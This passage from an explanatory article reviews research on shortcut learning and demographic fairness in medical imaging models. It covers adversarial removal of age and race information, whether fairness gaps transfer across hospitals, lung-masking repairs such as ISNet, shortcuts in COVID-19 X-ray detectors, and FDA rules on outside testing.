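| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% | 16 |
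| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 8 |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% | – | 2 |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 8 |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% | 8 |

A setting is one combination of collection, task and attribute. CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so it accounts for 16 of the 42 settings, including all eight that involve race. Two of the five collections come from the same place.

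Some settings also have very few cases. The Hanoi collection has about 44 X-rays with a collapsed lung, and 5% of all its X-rays come from patients aged 80 or over. If the condition is about equally common at all ages, only about two of the 44 come from this oldest group, too few to measure how often a model misses a collapsed lung in these patients.

### Adversarial removal step by step

The adversarial method, DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), splits the model into a feature extractor, which turns the X-ray into a representation, and a small network that diagnoses disease from that representation. A second small network, the adversary, is trained to predict the patient's age group from the same representation.

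For each batch of X-rays, the training computes two losses, one for errors in the diagnosis and one for errors in the age group. The diagnosis network changes its weights to reduce the first loss and the adversary changes its weights to reduce the second. The feature extractor also reduces the first loss, but it receives the adversary's signal with the sign reversed, so it changes in whatever direction makes age harder to predict. For a weight $\theta$ in the extractor, the update is

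$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{disease}}}{\partial\theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{age}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the removal counts. Suppose that increasing a weight slightly would raise the disease loss at a rate of 0.2 and the age loss at a rate of 0.6. Ordinary training would lower this weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bracket equals $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so the training raises the weight, which costs a little diagnostic accuracy and makes age harder to read.

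The adversary keeps learning as the representation changes, so the extractor has to keep adapting too. Developers discard the adversary after training. The other adversarial method, CDANN, removes only the differences between age groups among patients with the same diagnosis.

An adversary can fail to predict a demographic attribute because the model no longer encodes it or because the adversary is too weak to detect it. Yang and colleagues therefore froze each finished model and trained a new linear probe to predict the attribute. They measured encoding by how well the probe did, which can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

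### Results at the training hospital

The team measured fairness by underdiagnosis. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model misses a given disease, for the three diseases, or calls a sick patient healthy, for "no finding". The team compared patients aged 80 or over with those aged 18 to 40, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

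Models trained in the ordinary way encoded all the demographic attributes and had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age when predicting "no finding", 0.81 for age when predicting an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race when predicting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when predicting a collapsed lung.

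Removing demographic information worked well in Boston. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest groups. GroupDRO and DANN produced models that closed this gap and had a similar AUROC. Unequal disease rates in the test data caused part of the gap in ordinary models, but significant gaps remained when the team balanced the test patients by age, race and disease.

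Models with smaller fairness gaps were worse in ways that AUROC does not measure. In a well-calibrated model, for instance, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk are sick. For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. Correlations between the fairness gap and the calibration difference ranged from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age. These models also had lower average precision, so their positive predictions were less reliable on the whole.

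### Accuracy carried over, fairness often did not

Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, for every task and attribute. Fairness transferred much less consistently. For models detecting fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere. For models detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

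Fairness at the training hospital was negatively correlated with fairness at outside hospitals in five of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, and positively correlated but below 0.5 in three. In the other eight, it predicted fairness at outside hospitals at least moderately well. The correlations for the eight pairs that involve race depend on a single outside hospital system, so their signs might have been different with another system.

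These correlations across many models show that a developer can't rely on the fairness gap at the original hospital to pick the fairest model for another, but they don't measure how much of a particular repair's benefit remained at the new hospital.

An earlier workshop version, *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, found with five methods and five external hospitals that smaller gaps often don't transfer. It questioned whether removing demographic shortcuts is beneficial. The full study gives some reason to think it can be.

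### Choosing the model that encodes least

Developers usually have to choose a model before they see data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing one using only Boston data. They first excluded models whose AUROC was too far below that of the best ordinary model. In each of the 42 settings, they then compared the outside gap of the model each rule chose with that of the "oracle", the model with the smallest outside gap. A rule's score is the average amount by which its gap exceeded the oracle's.

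Choosing the model from which a probe could least accurately predict the attribute came closer to the oracle than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. In a second comparison, the team took the model with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, and DANN's came closest to the oracle on average.

The study shows the size of these advantages only in charts. Its text gives p-values of $9.6\times10^{-94}$ for least encoding against smallest gap and $1.9\times10^{-117}$ for DANN against ordinary training. These are too small to come from comparing 42 settings. The test the team used ranks the values from both sides together. With 42 values on each side, its smallest possible p-value is about $6\times10^{-25}$, which occurs only when every value on one side exceeds every value on the other.

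According to the methods section, the team drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are datasets of the original size sampled at random, with replacement, from the original data. If the test compared 1,000 resamples on each side, p-values this small are possible. But researchers can draw as many resamples as they like, and drawing more makes the p-value smaller without adding any patients or hospitals.

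On that assumption, it is possible to work backwards from the p-values to an effect size:

| Comparison | Published p-value | How often the first does better in a random pair of resamples |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probe accuracy against smallest home gap | $9.6\times10^{-94}$ | about 76% |
| Lowest probe AUROC against smallest home gap | $2.0\times10^{-12}$ | about 59% |
| DANN against ordinary training | $1.9\times10^{-117}$ | about 80% |

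The figure would be 50% if the two sides were equally good. The advantages are real tendencies in these data, but far from the near-certainty that the p-values suggest. The advantage in the second row is especially weak, although that row differs from the first only in how the probe's success is scored. Matching the two sides within each setting would be a better test and might show a more consistent advantage.

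### How both findings can be true

A small fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere, but removing demographic information helped on average. The second finding comes from ranking rules and methods by how close they came to the fairest model available. That model may itself have a large gap, so DANN can come closest to it and still treat groups unequally.

A model can also have a small gap between age groups at its training hospital for more than one reason. In an invented example, an enlarged heart is harder to see in older patients at the training hospital, so a model that ignores age misses it 4 percentage points more often in that group. A second model estimates age and raises older patients' scores just enough to close the gap. At another hospital, where the scanners show the heart equally well at every age, the first model has no gap, but the second misses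 the disease 4 points more often in younger patients. Choosing the model with the smaller gap at the training hospital would select the second, while choosing the one that encodes less information about age would select the first. But different scanners could equally well make the first model worse.

Chance is another reason to distrust the smallest home gap. Each task and attribute had up to 216 models to choose from. Boston's test data contained about 240 cases of a collapsed lung in patients aged 80 or over, so the miss rate for that group has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The smallest of 216 such gaps will usually be partly due to luck, and that part won't carry over to other hospitals.

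A theorem by Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, explains why testing on data from the same source as the training data is a poor way to measure the benefit of removing demographic information. They divide the image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the demographic attribute. Removal is effective if it takes away information about the attribute that ordinary training would have encoded. With unlimited data, ordinary training encodes that information only if it improves prediction of the label beyond what the disease features provide. Removal is harmless only if the same information does not improve prediction in the test data. Removal can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the test data have a different distribution from the training data.

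At a new hospital, then, removing a demographic attribute helps if the attribute is no longer informative there. The disease rates suggest that this varies by disease. The rate of enlarged hearts rises with age at Stanford too, although less steeply than in Boston (from 9.1% to 17.9%). A collapsed lung is about equally common in the youngest and oldest groups in Boston (3.6% and 3.0%) but much more common in the youngest at Stanford (12.5% and 5.0%). A model that learned how age relates to disease in Boston would therefore be roughly right about enlarged hearts at Stanford but wrong about collapsed lungs.

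### A gap that appeared between Stanford and Boston

To find out where an outside gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into the gap at home and the change for each group. For women and men this is

$$\text{new gap} = \text{home gap} + \text{change for women} - \text{change for men}$$

Their main example runs in the opposite direction to the rest of the study, with a model that learned to recognise "no finding" at Stanford and then moved to Boston. At Stanford it called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap of −0.1 points. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, to the disadvantage of women. The error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so out of every 1,000 sick patients of each sex, the model wrongly cleared 39 more women but only 8 more men. (The rounded figures add up to 3.0. Rounding, or a different sign convention for the first gap,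 could explain the remaining 0.2.)

Nearly all of the gap at the new hospital therefore arises because moving the model affects the groups unequally. A developer who checked only the gap at the original hospital would have found nothing to fix.

This is not evidence that removing one shortcut makes a model rely on another, because the model had ordinary training and no shortcut had been removed from it. The study also did not identify a replacement shortcut in the repaired models or measure reliance on one before and after the repair.

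A simpler cause is at least as plausible. A classifier makes a decision by comparing its score with a threshold, and Yang and colleagues attribute the higher error rates to a shift in the model's operating point on each group's ROC curve, which plots correct alarms against false ones. Only 10.0% of the Stanford X-rays have no finding, compared with 39.8% in Boston, and the scanners and patients differ too. If women's scores moved closer to the threshold than men's, the gap would open even if the model used the same features as before. Choosing a new threshold with some Boston data might narrow the gap, but a new shortcut would need a different fix.

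### When disease rates differ between groups

Age, sex and race are harder to treat as shortcuts than a printed word, because some of them are related to disease. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women. Yang and colleagues say that in such cases a model's reliance on the attribute should match the attribute's causal effect instead of falling to zero. Where race affects health through income or living conditions, the right amount of reliance may vary from place to place.

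*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that completely removing demographic information can even create the kind of gap it is supposed to close. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, the model must flag the same share of patients in every group. In the Boston data, 22.9% of the oldest patients and 6.8% of the youngest have an enlarged heart. If the model flagged 15% of each group, it could catch every sick young patient but would miss at least a third of the sick patients in the oldest group, because 15 flags per 100 patients cannot cover 23 cases. With equal flagging rates, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 16.1 percentage points, the difference between their disease rates.

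Removing only the demographic differences among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem and gives equal error rates across groups. Like the linear version that He and colleagues tested, this method still works when disease rates change, but it may not work with a new scanner. Patients with the same diagnosis may also differ in how severe their disease is, and forcing their representations to match can hide those differences in severity.

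DANN is designed to remove all demographic information, and CDANN to remove it within each diagnosis, so under this theory CDANN should do better on error rates. But in the Boston study, DANN had the lowest average gap at outside hospitals. Parikh and colleagues suggest that methods like DANN have looked good in earlier work because they remove only part of the information.

Their own results fit that idea fairly well. They compared ordinary training with both kinds of removal on five tables of personal data and two CheXpert tasks, after deleting half of the positive cases from the group with fewer of them. In the most extreme table, the best probe's AUROC for the group fell from 0.77 to 0.52, almost chance, and the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The gap widened in four of the five tables. On the X-rays, where the attribute was sex, the results were:

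| CheXpert task | Training | Disease AUROC | Sex readable (AUROC) | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| | Complete removal attempted | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| | Removal within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| | Complete removal attempted | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| | Removal within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

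Both kinds of removal reduced the gap but left sex partly readable. X-rays and tables differ in many other ways, so this is not a clean test of partial against complete removal. Both methods also made calibration less equal between women and men.

### Testing whether encoding causes the gap

The correlation between encoding and unfairness in Boston does not prove that one causes the other. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested for a causal link by changing how strongly models encode an attribute and measuring the effect on fairness. They count an attribute as a shortcut only if using it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, so a model may legitimately use age where doing so considerably improves performance.

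The method adds an age predictor to the disease model and multiplies the gradient it sends to the feature extractor by a chosen number. A negative number reverses the gradient, as in DANN, and reduces how much the model encodes age, while a positive number increases it. The team trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers with five random starting points each. It then froze each model and measured a new age predictor's average error in years, as well as how strongly the disease model's true and false positive rates changed with age.

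They applied this to fluid around the lungs in the NIH X-rays, where patients with the condition were on average 3.1 years older than those without it. They also made two altered training sets by leaving out some patients. In the table, a negative correlation means models that encoded age less were fairer.

| Training data | Age difference | Disease AUROC | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
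|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test detected a strong shortcut where the team had strengthened the association and no shortcut where they had removed it. Measuring only how well the models encoded age would have been misleading, because among models that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and 47% after biased training.

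On the biased data, reversing the signal roughly halved the unfairness, with a small loss of accuracy. Balancing the training data made the models fairer than training on the original data did, without lowering AUROC. In CheXpert, models that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps in detecting enlarged hearts (a correlation of 0.47), and some models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

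The results were different for skin photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients. But changing the encoding had no clear effect on fairness (correlation −0.18, not significant), so removing age from this model would probably not have made it fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older patients, or poorer labels.

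The method detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm it does, and it needs models that vary widely in how strongly they encode demographic information. The team also tested each model on data from the same source as its training data. Running the same 125 models at a second hospital would show whether the link between encoding and unfairness holds there, which neither this study nor the correlations from Boston can establish.

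### Newer studies

Later work partly supports these findings but does not repeat the comparison across 42 outside settings. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used linear erasure to reduce age-related gaps in underdiagnosis, but their training and test patients came from the same collections. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports fairer predictions on four CheXpert tasks after separating demographic information from disease information. Parikh and colleagues artificially changed disease rates but did not test their X-ray models on data from a new hospital.

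Newer models have also performed unequally across demographic groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model trained on X-rays and text matched or beat radiologists on 666 CheXpert images, with AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938 for three conditions, but had substantially larger disparities between groups than the radiologists did.

The evidence that low demographic encoding is an advantage at unseen hospitals therefore comes mainly from one study with one main training hospital. Replication could settle only part of the question, because every such repair depends on causal assumptions about the data, as *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out. Testing at more hospitals would show how often removing demographic information helps, but a developer would still need to know something about the next hospital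 to predict whether it will help there.

### Rules on outside testing in the United States

When Yang and colleagues published in 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers to test clinical AI on external data and relied on the developers' own assessments. Yang and colleagues argued that a developer's assurance of fairness at the time of testing is not enough, and that regulators should consider monitoring models in use.

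The FDA's guidance since then has not created a general duty to do either. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of an AI device and includes a sample model card, a short public summary of a model. The draft is marked as not for implementation, and its recommendations are nonbinding. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda.

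Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a developer can describe future changes to a device in advance, together with the tests they must pass, and then make them without a new application. This could help a developer who discovers a shortcut after a model is in hospitals, provided the plan covered that kind of repair.

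Monitoring is still at an early stage. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). In December, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reported a contract to build a system for tracking AI devices in use. Few devices have strong clinical evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) could link only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials, and found three that anyone had evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

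## Steering X-ray models away from artifacts and scanner cues, tested at other hospitals

Lung disease appears inside the lungs, so developers can outline the lungs on each training image and penalise a chest X-ray model for using anything outside the outline. The penalty covers printed markers, cables and image borders without anyone listing them. Two research teams tested this kind of fix on X-rays from different hospitals and reached different conclusions.

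### Training a network to ignore what lies outside a mask

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask outlining the region that should matter. The simplest method shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image but leaves test images intact.

Another method, ActDiff, compares each whole image $x$ with its shuffled version $x_{\text{masked}}$. If $o(x)$ is the activity that an image produces near the end of the network, ActDiff minimises

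$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss for wrong diagnoses and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if shuffling the background makes no difference to the activity. An adversarial method has the same aim, but trains a second network to tell the two kinds of activity apart.

The last two methods, GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons, penalise the network if small changes to pixels outside the mask would change its output. Right for the Right Reasons is the pixel penalty that Pahde and colleagues included in Reveal2Revise.

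The team simulated a shift between hospitals with two X-ray collections, PadChest from Spain and NIH from the United States, using an enlarged heart as the diagnosis. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, and the test set reversed these shares. Half of the X-rays came from each hospital and half showed the disease, so a model that relied only on the hospital would score an AUROC of 0.10 on the test. The circular mask hid the edges of the image because the two hospitals' X-rays differed far from the lungs.

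A second experiment used pneumonia X-rays and reversed the link between the disease and the beam direction. Here the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia. The team also trained and tested every method on data in which the disease had no link to the hospital or the beam direction.

To judge the heatmaps, they marked the most influential pixels, as many as the mask contained, and measured the overlap with the mask, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores are averages over ten training runs:

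| Training | Hospital reversed: AUROC | Hospital reversed: overlap | Hospital unrelated: AUROC | View reversed: AUROC | View reversed: overlap | View unrelated: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
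| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

When the link between hospital and disease was reversed, the best method raised the network's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.77, less than a third of the way to the 0.93 possible without the shortcut. The gains were larger when the shortcut was the X-ray view, where the ordinary network had done much worse than guessing. But the methods that helped most with the view also lowered the AUROC when the view was unrelated to the disease. Shuffling the background, for example, lowered it from 0.76 to 0.50, which is chance.

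### Better scores without better heatmaps

On the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no relation between how well a network's heatmaps matched the right region and how well it scored. If these methods worked by redirecting the network to that region, the networks with the best-placed heatmaps should also have scored highest. That happened only in an artificial task, where networks counted crosses and the shortcut was a small box in a corner. In the view experiment, ActDiff had the highest score and the lowest overlap with the right region, while GradMask tied for the highest overlap and did no better than guessing. In the hospital experiment, the network trained on shuffled backgrounds scored highest, although its heatmaps highlighted the patient's shoulder even more than the ordinary network's did.

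One likely reason is that a network can apply what it learned inside the mask to similar patterns outside it. The shortcut can also lie inside the mask. The average front-to-back and back-to-front X-rays in this study differed across the lungs, shoulders and torso, so no mask could separate the view from the disease. A heatmap centred on the lungs therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

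Both hospitals in the hospital experiment supplied training data, so it did not test the methods at an unseen hospital. The team also chose each method's settings using validation data with the same reversed association as the test data. Developers preparing for an unknown hospital would not have such data. On the other hand, a complete reversal is a harsher change than most real moves between hospitals, and the training sets were small (5,542 X-rays for the hospital experiment and 2,696 for the view experiment).

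### Penalising background relevance

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, tested a related repair on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Their method, ISNet, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which Pahde and colleagues used to find artifacts, to make a heatmap for every training image. A heatmap loss then measures how much relevance falls outside the lungs, whether it raises or lowers the score. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the training objective as a linear combination of two losses:

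$$L = a\,L_{\text{class}} + b\,L_{\text{heatmap}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights. If the word PORTABLE raises the pneumonia score, relevance appears in that corner, and the training changes the network until the relevance there is close to zero. Developers need the masks and heatmaps only during training. Afterwards the model runs like any other network of its size.

The team first added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image, depending on the diagnosis. They scored the models by F1, averaged over the classes. F1 is high only if a model finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it names that class. On COVID-19 X-rays, an ordinary network scored 0.775 when the test images had the same shapes, 0.434 when they had none and 0.195 when the shapes indicated the wrong diagnosis. ISNet scored 0.775 in all three tests.

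In the outside tests, models either distinguished between COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs or detected tuberculosis. For both tasks, the training data combined collections that each supplied different diagnoses. For example, all the tuberculosis cases came from one database and all the healthy X-rays from another. The table includes a model that isolates the lungs before classifying them and an attention-gated network that learns where to focus without being given masks.

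| Model | COVID-19, outside: F1 | COVID-19, outside: AUROC | Tuberculosis, home: F1 | Tuberculosis, outside: F1 | Tuberculosis, outside: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.546 | 0.808 | above 0.985 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Attention-gated network | 0.356 | 0.591 | above 0.985 | 0.613 | 0.717 |
| Lungs cut out first | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.955 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
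| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.974 | 0.738 | 0.809 |

ISNet scored best at outside sites on both tasks. For tuberculosis, the ordinary network did slightly better than ISNet on data from the home sites but far worse elsewhere, so choosing a model by its home score would have meant rejecting ISNet.

Most of the COVID-19 gain came from mistaking other pneumonia for COVID-19 less often. Of the 1,295 outside X-rays that showed other pneumonia, the ordinary network diagnosed COVID-19 in 608 and ISNet in 4. ISNet was no better at recognising healthy lungs, getting 210 of 370 right compared with the ordinary network's 211.

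### Why the two studies differ

The shortcut was weaker in the experiment of Viviano and colleagues, where the hospital agreed with the diagnosis for 90% of training images. Even an ordinary network could fit the other 10% better by learning what an enlarged heart looks like. In the tuberculosis data of Bassi and colleagues, the source always agreed with the diagnosis, so the ordinary network's performance could fall further at a new hospital and the repair could recover more of it.

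The masks also differed. A circular mask removes the corners of an X-ray but leaves much of the area around the lungs. For COVID-19, Bassi and colleagues used lung outlines produced by another network, which exclude the shoulders, the diaphragm and any text beside the chest. Those outlines contain some errors, and the team thinks hand-drawn ones might raise the scores further.

Results also depended on the kind of heatmap. When Bassi and colleagues replaced relevance propagation with a simpler gradient-based method, the F1 score on COVID-19 X-rays with planted shapes fell from 0.775 to between 0.417 and 0.544. With a shallower network and photographs of dogs, the two versions did about equally well. Right for the Right Reasons, which also uses gradients, had mixed results in both studies. It lowered the AUROC in the hospital experiment of Viviano and colleagues and on the outside COVID-19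 images, but raised it considerably for tuberculosis. Gradients may therefore be a poor guide for repairing deep networks, which would explain part of the disagreement.

The tests also measured different things. When a shortcut is reversed, a model that still relies on it makes errors, while at a new hospital the cue may be absent or uninformative. The ISNet experiments with planted shapes did include a reversed test, but a shape in the background is much easier to outline than a hospital's whole imaging style.

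ISNet's success is compatible with the finding about heatmaps. The model that isolates the lungs cannot use the background, yet its AUROC for tuberculosis on outside data was 0.667. The attention-gated network, which had relied heavily on the planted shapes, scored 0.717. The margins of error overlap, so this difference could be chance, but ignoring the background was clearly not enough for good performance elsewhere.

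Removing the background from the training images but not the test images can make a model unusable. When Bassi and colleagues trained a network on cut-out lungs and tested it on whole X-rays, its F1 score on the outside COVID-19 data fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Viviano and colleagues had some success training on altered images and testing on whole ones, perhaps because they shuffled the background instead of erasing it. Shuffling keeps the same range of brightness, so whole images differ less from the training images.

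### What COVID-19 detectors had learned

COVID-19 detectors became a common test of such repairs because early detectors failed badly at new hospitals. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the way many developers did early in the pandemic, combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from NIH with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly taken from scientific publications and websites. They expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset they built, where both kinds of image came from the same region of Spain.

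Each network then had to diagnose X-rays from the other dataset:

| Training data | Home AUROC | Outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and published images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two collections from one Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its above-chance performance and the second about 60%. Collecting both classes in one region did not help, perhaps because the Spanish images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and those with it came from several, at different times.

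The team checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models also had it, and it remained when the team counted outside X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Patients who tested positive but had clear lungs were therefore not the main cause.

Heatmaps highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test whether the networks relied on these cues. In the example they show, pasting a marker from a COVID-19 image onto a negative one raised the predicted probability of the disease from about one in a million to about 50%. Moving the shoulders of another negative X-ray to the top corners raised it from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. Both changes were significantly larger than those from random patches of the same size.

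Neither edit made a network confident that the patient was sick, and replacing the marker on a COVID-19 image with one from a negative image lowered the predicted probability of COVID-19 only from 99.995% to about 99%. A test that counted changed diagnoses could have missed most of this reliance on shortcuts. Alavi's theory predicts this when several shortcuts support one another.

To find cues that heatmaps might miss, the team trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and back. The model changed the markers and border brightness, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, so the networks could have learned some real signs of disease alongside the shortcuts.

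### When the outside test shares the shortcut

The network's outside score of 0.76 may partly reflect cues other than signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to predict a patient's sex or the direction of the beam also performed well on the other dataset. If sicker patients are more often X-rayed in bed at both hospitals, a COVID-19 model can use the beam direction to score well at both. Shoulder position also differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in the two datasets. The team concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

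This also limits how well a model's score at an outside hospital shows whether a repair worked. If a shortcut works at both the training hospital and the outside one, as a chest drain does for detecting a collapsed lung, removing it can lower the outside score even though the model now relies more on the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues did not repair their networks, but they recommended collecting images from the kind of patients the model will serve and processing them all the same way. They also pointed out that training a model to hide an image's source cannot work when each source supplies only one diagnosis, because hiding the source would also hide the diagnosis.

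### Contrast and sharpness

Keeping only the lungs in an X-ray removes the markers and borders, but the scanner also affects the pixels inside the lungs. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied two such effects, contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment, its settings and the software that processes the image. Pneumonia appears as a change in contrast, so developers can't simply erase contrast from the image.

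The team built a detector for each effect in three steps:

1. They took 46,894 X-rays with no findings from a Boston hospital, split them at random into two halves, and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only that change, because none of the patients had a disease to recognise.
2. They tried the detector on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. It should do no better than guessing there, and the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. When the team planted the effect in one class, the detectors separated the classes perfectly.
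3. They ran the detectors on other collections. A score far from 0.5 means that positive and negative images differ in contrast or sharpness.

In COVIDx, a popular public collection, the detectors distinguished COVID-19 images from the others with AUROCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. In three collections that medical professionals assembled, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford data, and tested both elsewhere:

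| Training data | Home | Wisconsin | Spain | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model that scored perfectly on its own dataset was almost useless elsewhere, while the one with a modest score on its own dataset kept nearly all of its performance. Other differences between the two collections probably contributed to this gap, since the detectors show that contrast and sharpness could serve as shortcuts in COVIDx but not how much the model relied on them. The team suggested standardising contrast and sharpness without changing the signs of disease, or collecting the data more carefully, but did not test any repair.

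Magnetic resonance scanners can leave a similar cue. In *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025), all training images with a breast tumour came from scanners of one magnetic field strength, and all those without a tumour came from scanners of another. People cannot see the difference, but a network reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern and 52% on test images without it. Test accuracy was 69% to 77% in similar experiments with ethnicity, menopause and type of surgery, so the networks did not rely equally on every association. All the scans came from one hospital, and this study did not test a repair either.

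### A penalty that names no feature

Since contrast and sharpness are hard to outline or erase, another option is to train a network to use more features of every kind. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, tested a method that does this by penalising large outputs. In its simpler form, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\hat y\rVert^2$$

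where $\hat y$ is the network's raw score before its conversion into a probability. In ordinary training, one easy feature can make the raw scores so large that hardly any error remains from which to learn the others. The penalty makes large scores costly, which leaves more reason to learn additional features.

The largest gain was on tissue slides. The team trained networks to detect prostate cancer and tested them on four collections, each less like the training data than the one before. Compared with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, spectral decoupling raised accuracy by 0.35, 1.0 and 3.6 percentage points on the first three collections, and by 9.5 points on the fourth, which came from another medical centre, in the Netherlands.

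Differences in staining seem to explain much of that gain. When the team adjusted the outside slides to match the colours of the training slides, the network trained with weight decay improved by 7.5 points, although spectral decoupling still did better. Spectral decoupling thus made the network less sensitive to a difference between laboratories that the team had not specifically trained it to ignore.

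It did not prevent shortcut learning on chest X-rays. The team trained COVID-19 models first on Spanish data whose positive and negative images came from similar sources. They then added PadChest, a large collection from a single hospital that supplied most of the negative images:

| Training data | Weight decay, outside AUROC | Spectral decoupling, outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sources | 0.778 | 0.812 |
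| PadChest added | 0.711 | 0.747 |

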